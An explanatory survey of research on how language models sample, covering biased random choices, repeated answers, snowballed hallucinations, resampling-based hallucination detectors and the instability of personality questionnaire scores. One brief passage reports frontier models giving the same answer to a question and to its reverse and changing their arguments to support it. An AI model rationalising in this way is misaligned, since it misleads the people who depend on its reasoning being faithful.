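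Experiments in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) fit this account. In 1,024 separate calls asking for a random digit from 0 to 9, models strongly favoured some digits. When each prompt included all the previous draws, Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices came reasonably close to uniform. When it included only the latest draw, the choices were still strongly biased, and the model tended to alternate between 7 and either 1 or 2.

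The researchers also requested a list many times and looked at the first value in each. These first values did not follow the requested distribution. When the model generates a first value, it has no earlier draws in the response to correct for.

### Balanced lists that are not random

A list in which every number appears equally often may still not resemble random draws. Ten random draws from 1 to 10 will all be different only about once in 2,756 attempts. Gu and colleagues found that a model with its full record of draws in context tended to avoid numbers it had drawn recently, and that some lists repeated the same pattern every ten values. The chi-square test would miss this because it ignores order, so even a list that counted from 1 to 10 a hundred times would get a perfect score.

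When Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 for lists of 50 to 2,000 values, the error fell at first as the lists grew, then rose steadily past 1,000 values. They attribute this to two opposing effects, correction and drift. A longer list gives the model more earlier values to use in correcting its output, but each new value also depends on more of that output, including any odd patterns in it. This explanation is plausible, but they measured only the total error, so they cannot separate the two effects.

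They report that the distance also drifts slightly upward in separate calls, and suggest that larger samples expose more of the mismatch. Larger samples would explain stronger statistical evidence of a mismatch, but not why the distance grows. If the calls are independent and the model's distribution is fixed, the expected distance can only fall or stay the same. The drift is more likely due to chance or a change in the service during the experiment.

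### The same lottery ticket

Asking repeatedly for lottery tickets combines both kinds of request, because each response contains several numbers. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six AI services for six different numbers from 1 to 49. He called each service 200 times, using four wordings equally often.

No valid ticket repeated a number, and the average number for each service was between 24.4 and 27.0, close to the expected 25. But the services often gave the same ticket in separate calls. GPT-5.6 Luna produced only eight different tickets in 200 calls, and 101 of its answers were 7, 14, 22, 31, 38, 46. For each of the six services, the most common ticket made up between 22.5 and 68 percent of valid answers. If tickets were drawn at random, the chance of even one repeat in 200 draws would be about one in 700.

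The wording of the prompt made a large difference for some services. Grok 4.5 gave its most common set of numbers in 8 percent of answers when simply asked for six random numbers, but in 72 percent when asked for lottery numbers. Żatuchin could not rule out that some providers had stored an earlier answer and sent it again, which would make their models look more repetitive than they are.

### Where the favourites come from

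Much of the concentration seems to arise in *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Gu and colleagues had two versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B immediately name a digit from 0 to 9. The base version gave no digit a probability above 14 percent, while the post-trained version gave the digit 3 a probability of 69 percent. Jang and colleagues found that OLMo 2's errors grew at each successive stage of post-training. Further training on computer code did not have this effect on another model, Qwen2.5, so extra training alone is not enough to cause it.

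Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human raters are partly responsible. Developers often train models on people's choices between responses, and people tend to prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses, raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the text that a base model found more probable. If several answers are equally good, training on such ratings changes their probabilities to

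new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, with γ greater than 1

If γ is 3, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes eight times as likely. But training on human preferences cannot be the whole explanation, because Jang and colleagues saw the same concentration in a Mistral model that, according to its developer, was post-trained only to imitate example responses.

Reasoning before answering does not reliably help, because most methods of choosing at random need a random choice to begin with. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) examines the reasoning a small version of DeepSeek-R1 produced when picking a number. The reasoning included plans to roll imaginary dice, consult a clock the model didn't have and run a program it couldn't run. The model often dropped these methods and simply chose a number, in many cases a well-known favourite such as 42 or 73.

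Models can use randomness supplied in the prompt. When Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt, Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters converted it correctly into uniform and Gaussian draws. When the models had to generate the starting number themselves, their draws were biased again.

Training can also reduce the problem. *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2*, a summary of experiments posted on the forum LessWrong, describes models trained to match known mathematical distributions. Before training, Qwen3 14B put 80 percent of its probability on Wednesday when asked for a random weekday. Afterward it put about 40 percent there, even though the training used only numbers. The training also lowered scores on a test of school mathematics.

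### Similar answers to open-ended requests

The same repetition may affect jokes, stories and advice. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the responses into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and measured their similarity on a scale with a maximum of 1. In 79 percent of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82.

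Responses to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but they are a weak baseline because any two answers to one request share a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compares answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 percent of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

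Counting how many responses share an idea gives clearer evidence. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 responses compared it to a river. This doesn't prove that models are less varied than people, who have made the same comparison since antiquity. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

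### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose asking for several answers in one response, each with a probability, to make the output more varied. For example, someone who wants a joke about coffee would ask for five jokes and the probability of each. The researchers argue that even if a model always gives the most typical response to a prompt, the most typical response to a request for a range of jokes is a varied set. In creative writing, this method produced output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for the same total number of pieces one at a time.

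The probabilities may not be necessary. Zhang and colleagues found that their method beat plain lists, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that it did no better than a plain request for all the answers. On simple questions with many possible answers, 100 answers from a small Llama model covered 92 percent of the possibilities with the plain request and 89 percent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

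Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's output with a requested distribution using *total variation distance*, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Separate calls scored 0.52, while a list and a set of stated probabilities each scored 0.03. Stating the probabilities was easy because the prompt had already supplied the correct ones. In a harder test, GPT-4o had to estimate how the public had answered opinion surveys. The distance was 0.46 when the researchers combined separate calls in which GPT-4o played individual respondents, and 0.22 when they asked for the whole distribution at once.

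A model generates each item in a list with the earlier items in its context, so the items are not independent samples. Their range may be much wider than the range of answers people receive in separate responses. If a thousand people each ask for one joke, the model generates each joke without the others in its context, so it cannot use them to avoid repeats. Two separate requests for five jokes may also return the same five.

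### When agreement is too high

The right amount of agreement depends on the task. Two samples should always agree on a question with one correct answer, but only 10 percent of the time on a fair choice among ten numbers. GPT-4o picks 7 so often that two samples agree at least 94 percent of the time. High agreement is a defect whenever the task calls for more variety than the model provides. For example, *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) points out that repeated attempts at a mathematical proof are useful only if they explore different lines of reasoning. According to *PRISM* (2026), a lack of variety can also slow a model's training, because the model learns little from feedback on near-identical attempts.

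Predictable choices can also create a security risk. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, and told them to choose each with equal probability so that attackers could not exploit a pattern. Even an attacker who knows the patrol's habits will succeed only 75 percent of the time if the patrol follows this instruction. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70 percent of the time and server B nearly 30 percent, leaving A and D almost unguarded. No single inspection would have revealed this bias, but an attacker who had noticed it would succeed 99.9 percent of the time.

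## Factual answers that support an early mistake

In 2023, researchers asked GPT-4 whether 9791 is a prime number. It answered no and gave the factorisation 13 × 751. But 13 × 751 is 9763, and 9791 is prime. In a new conversation, the researchers asked whether 9791 is divisible by 13 and whether it is divisible by 751. GPT-4 correctly answered no both times.

A false statement that a model presents as fact is known as a *hallucination*. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) calls this factorisation a *snowballed* hallucination, because it follows from an earlier mistake. Once the response began with "No", a factorisation was the natural way to continue, and any factorisation of a prime number is false. The second sentence of the response supports the first, and this coherence makes the mistake more convincing.

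The researchers wrote 500 yes-or-no questions of each of three kinds:

- *Primes*: whether a number is prime. All 500 numbers were primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the correct answer was always yes.
- *Senators*: whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The correct answer was always no.
- *Flights*: whether a traveller could get from one city to another, given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities. The correct answer was always no.

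A wrong answer to any of these questions needs a specific false claim to support it, such as a pair of factors, a senator's name or a flight that isn't on the list. The researchers extracted each false claim and asked the same model about it in a new conversation. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got wrong at temperature zero and the percentage of those mistakes for which it later rejected its own claim.

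| Questions | ChatGPT wrong | Claim later rejected | GPT-4 wrong | Claim later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 67.8 | 36.9 | 74.8 | 92.5 |
| Senators | 30.6 | 68.6 | 87.0 | 74.3 |
| Flights | 82.0 | 96.6 | 88.4 | 94.3 |
| Average | 60.1 | 67.4 | 83.4 | 87.0 |

The paper is best known for the two averages of 67 and 87 percent, which conceal a wide range. ChatGPT rejected nearly all its invented flights but little more than a third of its false factors. (Its figure for senators may be slightly too high, because the count printed beside it, 98 of 153, is 64 percent.)

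Zhang and colleagues attribute the early mistakes to the order of the answer. Both models began more than 95 percent of their answers with "yes" or "no", so they had to choose that word before writing out any reasoning. The researchers cite theoretical results showing that, if standard conjectures hold, models of this type can't solve large enough problems about primes or routes in the computation for a single token.

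The correct answer to almost every follow-up question that mattered was no, so a model inclined to say no would look good at catching its own mistakes. Adding some questions about true factors and real flights would have tested for this. But an inclination to say no can't easily explain all the results, because GPT-4 had wrongly said yes to most of the original questions about flights and senators.

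The follow-ups were also different questions, so they don't measure stability across samples. The researchers' temperature test is better evidence of that. GPT-4 was still wrong about 82 percent of the time at temperature 0.9. With an error rate that high, two sampled yes-or-no answers to the same question must match at least 70 percent of the time on average, so asking GPT-4 again would probably have produced the same wrong answer.

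### Models that reason before they answer

These results describe models that are now obsolete. The paper also reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to each question reduced average error rates from 60 to 9 percent for ChatGPT and from 83 to 4 percent for GPT-4. Snowballing persisted in the remaining mistakes. GPT-4 made 58 mistakes, and 55 of them included a false claim that it rejected when asked separately.

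*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, none of them reasoning models, on the same three sets of questions. GPT-4 was wrong in 86 percent of its responses and Llama 3 70B in 87 percent. The small RedPajama 3B was wrong in only 39 percent, but this is poor evidence of ability, since a model that always answered no would be wrong on only a third of the questions.

Evidence about reasoning models comes from other tests. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response, then let the model continue. Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

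blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own text) / (accuracy after the same error from the user)

A model that corrects its own errors as well as the user's scores 0, and one that corrects only the user's scores 1. Fourteen open models without reasoning averaged 0.645. Reasoning models scored close to 0, and some scored below it. For example, a version of Llama 70B trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 solved school mathematics problems correctly 88.9 percent of the time after a user's error and 91.6 percent after an error in its own text, which gives a blind spot score of −0.03.

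Tsui attributes the difference to training data. The responses used to train ordinary assistants almost never contain a mistake followed by a correction, while those used to train reasoning models are full of words like "wait" and "however". Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the ordinary models' blind spot by 89.3 percent, so they evidently already had much of the ability to correct themselves.

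The errors in this test were planted. When Tsui showed models their own mistakes as if a user had written them, the models caught 4.3 to 10.8 percent, far below the 67 and 87 percent that Zhang and colleagues reported. However, Zhang and colleagues had chosen questions whose false justifications are easy to check, and they asked about each claim directly. Tsui's figures are a lower bound on the share of their own mistakes that models could have caught, but they suggest that easily recognised mistakes may be a small share of the total.

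Reasoning also seems to keep errors in earlier turns of a conversation from causing errors in later ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models without reasoning made more errors after seeing their own earlier errors, and larger models were no less susceptible. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 as with an error-free history, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

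Reasoning is also text in the context, so a mistake can start there. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-OSS 20B first expressed uncertainty, then increasing confidence. With longer reasoning, its wrong answers appeared earlier and recurred more often, frequently with invented details to support them. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports a case in which a model corrected itself, then introduced new assumptions and reasoned to a false conclusion.

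Models also have trouble ignoring bad reasoning that someone else has put in their context. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that large reasoning models identified irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly, but recovered poorly when the researchers inserted the same thoughts into their reasoning. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that failed attempts in the context made similar errors more likely in new attempts, even when the failed attempts were labelled incorrect. Frontier models were less affected than small ones. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered multiple-choice science questions, and more than 75 percent of their wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation.

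The newest of these tests, *PHRBench* (2026), compared 18 models' accuracy when the prompt contained true background statements with their accuracy when it contained false ones. Accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average with false statements, and 16.9 points lower for GPT-5.2. These statements came from the prompt, so a model's own mistakes may have a different effect.

A hasty yes or no followed by a false defence is therefore much less of a concern in models that work out the answer first. Reasoning doesn't always help, however. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on step-by-step problems, but did slightly worse on the logic test LogiQA2, with 54.1 percent correct against 58.4 percent.

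Models can also rationalise an answer without making an early mistake. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes frontier models that gave the same answer, such as "no", to both a question and its reverse, and changed their arguments to support it. Each response was coherent, and only comparing the two revealed the contradiction.

### What the 17.7 percent figure counts

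Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, report that 17.7 percent of the sentences ChatGPT wrote in encyclopaedia-style descriptions were self-contradictory. This sounds as though a reader would find a contradiction in about one sentence out of six. But the researchers obtained the contradicting sentences in a different way:

1. They asked the model to describe a person or thing, at temperature 1. One of the subjects was William T. Freeman, a computer scientist.
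2. They took one sentence from the description, such as "He was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States."
3. Software reduced the sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, and the researchers removed the object, leaving "He; was born; ___".
4. They gave the model the text before that sentence and asked for a new sentence that filled the gap. ChatGPT wrote, "He was born in 1960."
5. They checked whether the two sentences contradicted each other.

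The model writes the second sentence without seeing the first, and the second sentence never appears in the description. This is similar to resampling the description from just before each sentence, except that the instructions change and, for ChatGPT and GPT-4, the temperature drops to zero. The 17.7 percent figure is therefore much closer to a measure of instability across samples than to a count of contradictions within a response.

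Three of the researchers judged the contradictions in 360 descriptions of 30 subjects. The contradiction rates for the other models were 15.7 percent for GPT-4, 19.0 percent for Llama 2 70B and 22.9 percent for the smaller Vicuna 13B. ChatGPT's descriptions averaged 9.6 sentences, so a typical description contained one or two statements that the model would contradict if it wrote them again.

Two contradictory sentences can't both be true, so checking for contradictions can find errors without an outside source. But it doesn't show which sentence is wrong. In Freeman's case, the Wikipedia article that the researchers cite gives his birth year as 1957. Both sentences were false in 63.1 percent of ChatGPT's contradictions.

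### Contradictions within one text

Mündler and colleagues leave contradictions between different parts of a text to future work. Such contradictions probably occur at a rate below 17.7 percent, because a short biography seldom gives the same fact twice, and when it does, the model can copy the first version from its context. The model has more chances to contradict itself in longer texts.

*Lost in Stories* (2026) looks for contradictions that a reader would come across. Its benchmark, ConStory-Bench, uses four kinds of task in which models write long stories, and sorts the contradictions into five categories with 19 subtypes. The paper also examines whether contradictions increase with length, where in the story they occur, and which kinds appear together.

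Stories are a good test of memory for earlier text because a character's eye colour has no correct value except the one the story has already given. They are less informative about factual writing, since a model that has learned a scientist's date of birth well should give the same date on page one and page thirty even if it doesn't use page one. The benchmark therefore doesn't supply the missing figure for encyclopaedia articles or reports.

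### Detecting invented facts by asking again

Several methods detect hallucinations by drawing more samples and looking for disagreements like the one over Freeman's birth year. One of the first was SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023. As *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) explains, it assumes that samples for the same input will probably diverge when the response is a hallucination. It works as follows:

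1. Split the response into sentences.
2. Draw several more samples for the same prompt, with the temperature above zero.
3. For each sentence, measure how well each of the new samples supports it.
4. Average the results, and flag sentences with little support.

A related method in *HalluScan* (2026) scores whole responses. It draws five samples at temperature 0.7, breaks each into separate claims and compares every pair:

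agreement = (claims in both responses) / (different claims in either response)

If two responses make four claims each and share three, they make five different claims in total, so their agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. The hallucination score is 1 minus the average agreement over all ten pairs. The score is low only if the samples mention the same facts, so two accurate biographies that cover different parts of a person's life would raise it.

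*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, is better suited to short answers. It groups answers by meaning, so "Lyon" and "It was signed in Lyon" count as the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. In the simplest version, if pᵢ is the share of samples in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose ten samples about where a treaty was signed give Lyon six times, Lille three times and Paris once. Then

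H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers named Lyon, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if each named a different city. A detector flags answers whose entropy exceeds a chosen threshold.

The grouping rule can separate answers that don't conflict. "Queens, New York" implies "New York City", but not the other way round, so these two answers for Feynman's birthplace would fall into different groups. The result also depends on which part of the answer is compared. If ten samples all denied that 9791 is prime but gave ten different factorisations, the entropy would be 0 for the yes-or-no answers and 2.30 for the factorisations. Resampling would therefore detect the invented factorisations but not the original mistake they support.

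### Are consistent answers more often correct?

These methods rely on the *consistency hypothesis*, as Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) call it in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, and none of them checks facts against the world. Its most useful version in practice is that a correct answer resembles the other samples for the same question more than an incorrect answer does. A detector can apply this without knowing which of the other samples are correct.

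The researchers tested it on eight datasets of questions, summaries and database queries, with 30 samples for each item. In all eight, correct answers were on average more similar to the other samples than incorrect ones were. Average similarity also worked fairly well as a confidence score for separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers measured this with *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. The best AUROCs were 0.85 and 0.80 on two sets of questions and 0.76 on database queries, compared with 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62 for the model's own token probabilities.

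Some of this advantage may come from the study's design. The 30 samples came from six temperatures between 0.25 and 1.5. High temperatures tend to make answers both less accurate and less alike, so mixing temperatures would strengthen the link between accuracy and similarity, and the researchers found that it did. They also judged answers to questions by how many words the answers shared with a reference, and answers that share words with the same reference tend to share words with each other. The result for database queries is more convincing on this point, because a query counted as correct only if it returned the right data. The models were mostly from 2023 and 2024.

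Even when consistency strongly predicts accuracy on average, a model can still give the same wrong answer to some questions every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these *self-consistent errors*. They took the answer a model gave at temperature zero and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 had the same meaning, they counted it as a self-consistent error.

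Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at detecting errors that varied across samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy, which is 0 when every sample agrees. A detector that flags high entropy therefore can't rank a self-consistent error above any correct answer.

In the same study, as Qwen and Llama models grew, errors that varied between samples became much less common, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Resampling therefore misses a larger share of the mistakes that larger models make. Methods that don't use resampling, such as asking the model whether its answer is true or training a small classifier on its internal activity, also did worse on self-consistent errors.

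A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues added a classifier that used another model's internal activity, and scores on self-consistent errors rose from a range of 0.75 to 0.86 to a range of 0.81 to 0.93 when training and testing used the same dataset.

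Two studies that varied the prompt instead of drawing repeated samples found similar limits. In *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), several hallucination detectors' scores tracked consistency across versions of a prompt more closely than correctness. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a medical case study in which models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for benchmark performance.

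### Contradictory security advice

In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (June 2026) measured both the quality and the stability of models' answers to 270 requests for advice about digital security and privacy, taken from real conversations. They put each request to five models ten times. They used the three commercial models in the study as judges and averaged their scores to reduce the effect of each one's bias towards particular models.

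 The table gives the average quality score out of 10 and the number of requests that each model answered consistently.

| Model | Average quality | Consistent requests (of 270) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 8.67 | 262 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 8.52 | 255 |
| Claude 4.7 | 8.47 | 249 |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 242 |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 263 |

Llama 4 gave the worst advice and was the most consistent, though by only one request over GPT 5.5. Its mistakes included a claim that Google Workspace can automatically delete inactive users' accounts.

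Good answers could also conflict. When the researchers asked whether HTTPS, the secure web protocol, makes a site safe, two of Claude 4.7's answers scored at least 9. According to one, HTTPS guarantees encryption and validates the site's domain, but according to the other, it guarantees only encryption.

The consistency measure is lenient. For each request, the researchers compared all 45 pairs of responses, scored how far the relevant passages implied each other, and counted the request as consistent if the average score exceeded 0.5. Suppose seven of the ten responses say one thing and the other three say the opposite, and that pairs score 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. Then 24 of the 45 pairs agree and the average is 0.53, so the request counts as consistent, even though two people who asked the question would get contradictory advice 47 percent of the time.

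The commercial models could also search the web, so separate runs may have had different pages in their contexts. Some of their disagreement could come from the search results rather than the random choice of tokens, but someone who wants advice gets inconsistent answers either way.

### Whether the two kinds of contradiction go together

Kim and colleagues compared separate responses, while *Lost in Stories* examines single texts. No known study measures both kinds of contradiction on the same items and correlates them. They could rise together, because a model that hasn't learned a date may write different dates on different pages as well as in different samples. One could also occur without the other, as in the imaginary model that flips a coin and then repeats the result, which contradicts itself across samples but not within a response.

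The closest evidence comes from questionnaires. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared models with people on repeated questions and on pairs of opposite personality statements. People endorsed both statements in a pair, or rejected both, about 8 percent of the time. One model, Scout, repeated its earlier answers more reliably than people did, but contradicted itself on opposite statements more often.

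## Questionnaires on personality and values

Psychologists check questionnaires for two properties that resemble coherence and stability. *Internal consistency* is how well a person's answers to different questions about the same trait agree. For example, someone who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I tend to be quiet". *Test-retest reliability* is how similar scores are when the same people take the questionnaire again. Researchers now also give these questionnaires to language models. But the usual statistics for both properties assume a group of respondents who differ from each other, so they can be misleading when all the answers come from one model.

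### What Cronbach's alpha measures

The standard measure of internal consistency is *Cronbach's alpha*. For a trait with k questions, it is

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σₜ²)

where σᵢ² is the variance of the respondents' ratings on question i, and σₜ² is the variance of their total scores. Before the calculation, researchers reverse the ratings on questions worded the opposite way, so that a 5 for "I tend to be quiet" becomes a 1 for talkativeness. If the ratings rise and fall together from one respondent to the next, the totals vary a lot and alpha approaches 1. If the ratings are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is 0.

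In the imaginary talkativeness questionnaire that illustrated the intraclass correlation, one model gave three responses: (5, 5, 4, 5), (2, 1, 2, 2) and (4, 4, 5, 4). The variances of the four questions add up to 11.33, and the variance of the totals (19, 7 and 17) is 41.33. Alpha is therefore 4/3 × (1 − 11.33/41.33), or 0.97.

If the answers came from three people, an alpha of 0.97 would be excellent, because the answers to all four questions would consistently distinguish talkative people from quiet ones. For three samples of one model, the same alpha means that the model described itself coherently within each response but differently across responses. If all three responses had been (5, 5, 4, 5), every variance would be 0 and alpha would be undefined.

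The table shows what happens when one model repeatedly answers 12 questions that measure a trait, rating each from 1 to 5.

| How the model answers | Variance of the total score | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| The same ratings every time | 0 | Undefined |
| The same ratings, but each is independently one point higher in 10 percent of samples | 1.08 | 0 |
| Every rating at random | 24 | 0 |
| All 2s or all 4s, with equal probability | 144 | 1 |

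Alpha is the same for a model that is almost perfectly stable and one that answers at random. It is highest for a model whose personality changes from one sample to the next. Researchers who report alpha across repeated samples therefore also need to report the variance.

Test-retest reliability has a similar problem. Psychologists usually measure it as the correlation between people's scores on two occasions, which is high if those who scored above average the first time do so again. A single model provides only one pair of scores, which is too few to compute a correlation. Researchers can use several models or personas as the respondents, but the correlation then depends on how much the respondents differ from one another as well as on how consistent each one is.

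### One respondent or a population

Disagreement between samples is a fault if the model counts as one respondent. If the model stands in for a population, as in a simulated survey, its samples should differ from each other as people do, but each should still be coherent. An alpha of 0.97 across samples would be a good result in such a survey.

Random variation alone doesn't produce such a population. The responses of a model that rates everything at random vary widely, but none resembles the response of a person with a settled character.

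Separate sessions with one model may vary much less than separate people would. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models whether patients are responsible for illnesses that their own habits may have caused. They ran ten independent sessions for each condition, treating each session as a new participant, but individual models often gave the same answer in a majority of trials.

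### A hundred runs of the same questionnaire

In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested stability by giving four models the BFI-2, a questionnaire on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Each model completed it 100 times, in independent runs. Sixty people took it twice, two weeks apart.

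Each trait score is the sum of 12 ratings and lies between 12 and 60. GPT-4o's conscientiousness score averaged 55.12 with a variance of 1.38, so a typical run was about one point from the average. Llama 3.1 8B was the least stable model, with variances between 8.4 and 11.9 on the original questionnaire.

The highest variance on any version of the questionnaire was 14.6, far below the 144 of the imaginary model that switches between all 2s and all 4s. These models therefore did not take on very different personalities from run to run. Even if the 12 ratings always moved together, a variance of 14.6 would mean that each typically shifted by only 0.3 points.

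Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were much less stable than people, but they report variances for the models and correlations for the people, which are not directly comparable. A rough conversion is possible if the spread of people's scores is the same on both occasions:

variance of one person's scores ≈ (1 − r) × variance across people

where r is the test-retest correlation. Suppose people's trait scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, and so a variance of 64. The correlation for agreeableness was 0.764, which implies a variance of about 15 for one person. All four models had lower variances than that on agreeableness, between 1.7 and 9.3. For neuroticism, where the correlation was 0.903, the implied variance is about 6, which is higher than GPT-4o's 2.3 but lower than Llama's 11.9. The larger models may therefore have been steadier than the people, who also had two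 weeks in which to change.

The scores varied between runs, although the researchers say that they fixed the random seeds. Resetting the seed before every run should have made the runs nearly identical, so they may have set it only once, or the setting may have had no effect.

They also wrote three reworded versions of the questionnaire and ran each 100 times, so readers can compare the effect of rewording with the effect of resampling. The table gives average conscientiousness scores.

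| Model | Original | Standard deviation across runs of the original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1 | 1.2 | 52.4 | 57.4 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek | 56.4 | 1.7 | 58.7 | 57.1 | 59.1 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 38.6 | 2.3 | 36.9 | 31.9 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5 | 3.0 | 43.3 | 42.1 | 45.8 |

GPT-4o's average fell by 6.4 points in the third version, more than five times its standard deviation across runs of the original. Llama's rose by more than 10 points. Rewording therefore changed both models' scores more than their stability across samples would suggest. DeepSeek's scores changed much less. ChatGLM3-6B's scores fell in the second version partly because it often refused to answer questions, so the drop doesn't only reflect a change in the trait it described.

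### Changing the order of the questions

PERSIST (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*), the largest of these personality studies, mostly varied the questions. It collected over two million responses. The abstract gives 25 open models, but the methods section lists 29 models, including two versions of Claude. The study used a 44-question version of the Big Five Inventory and the 27-question Short Dark Triad, which covers Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

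In the main experiment, the models answered the questions one at a time, with earlier questions and answers in the context. The researchers repeated the conversation with 250 random question orders. The published version, from March 2026, still used temperature zero for everything except the comparison of reasoning modes, which used 0.6. The main results therefore mostly measure robustness to changes in question order, and provide little evidence about how much answers would vary if the order stayed the same and the model drew its tokens at random.

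Larger models gave steadier ratings, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. For comparison, a rating that is 4 in 90 percent of the orders and 5 in the rest has a standard deviation of 0.3, and two randomly chosen orders would produce the same rating 82 percent of the time. A few questions may also vary much more than the average.

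Tosato and colleagues consider this instability substantial and suggest that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. Their experiment can't establish that architecture is the cause, since it did not isolate its effect. They also did not have people answer the questions in many different orders, so it is unclear how unusual the variation is. Larger models were more consistent, but this may be partly because they gave more extreme trait scores, and a rating near the end of the scale has less room to vary.

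The variation does not seem to come mainly from the many questions that make little sense for a computer program. When the researchers adapted the questions, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", the ratings varied about as much as before.

The researchers also used 100 paraphrases of each question. For the four models with more than 50 billion parameters in this comparison, paraphrasing caused more variation than reordering alone. For the 19 smaller models, paraphrasing made no significant difference.

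### What earlier answers and reasoning do

To test whether models use their earlier answers to stay consistent, Tosato and colleagues compared full conversations with questions asked in isolation. They varied the wording of the questions, not their order, because order can't matter when each question has its own context. Having the conversation history made ratings steadier for the four largest models but much less steady for the 19 smaller ones.

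Conditioning on earlier text could explain both results. If a model begins every conversation with similar answers, having those answers in its context can keep later ones similar. If its early answers differ between conversations, the later ones may follow them and differ too, though each conversation could still be coherent. The study can't confirm this because it did not measure how well the answers within a conversation agreed. The researchers list the lack of an alpha calculation among the study's limitations.

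Conversation history may affect the spread of scores more than their average. In the study of medical responsibility, Hosseini and colleagues found qualitatively the same results when they asked each question without that history.

Reasoning before each answer made the ratings less stable. In GPT-OSS models, variation increased with the amount of reasoning, and in Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models, it was higher with reasoning on than off. Yet reasoning generally raised the probability that the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models assigned to each rating they gave. The researchers measured this with *perplexity*, which here is 1/p, where p is that probability. A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty, and 2 means a probability of one half.

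According to Tosato and colleagues, the models gave different ratings in different runs because they generated different justifications. This would also explain the greater certainty, since a model that has written several sentences in favour of a 4 is very likely to answer 4. In another run, it may argue just as clearly for a 3. Ratings therefore agree less across responses, even though each one fits the reasoning in its own response better.

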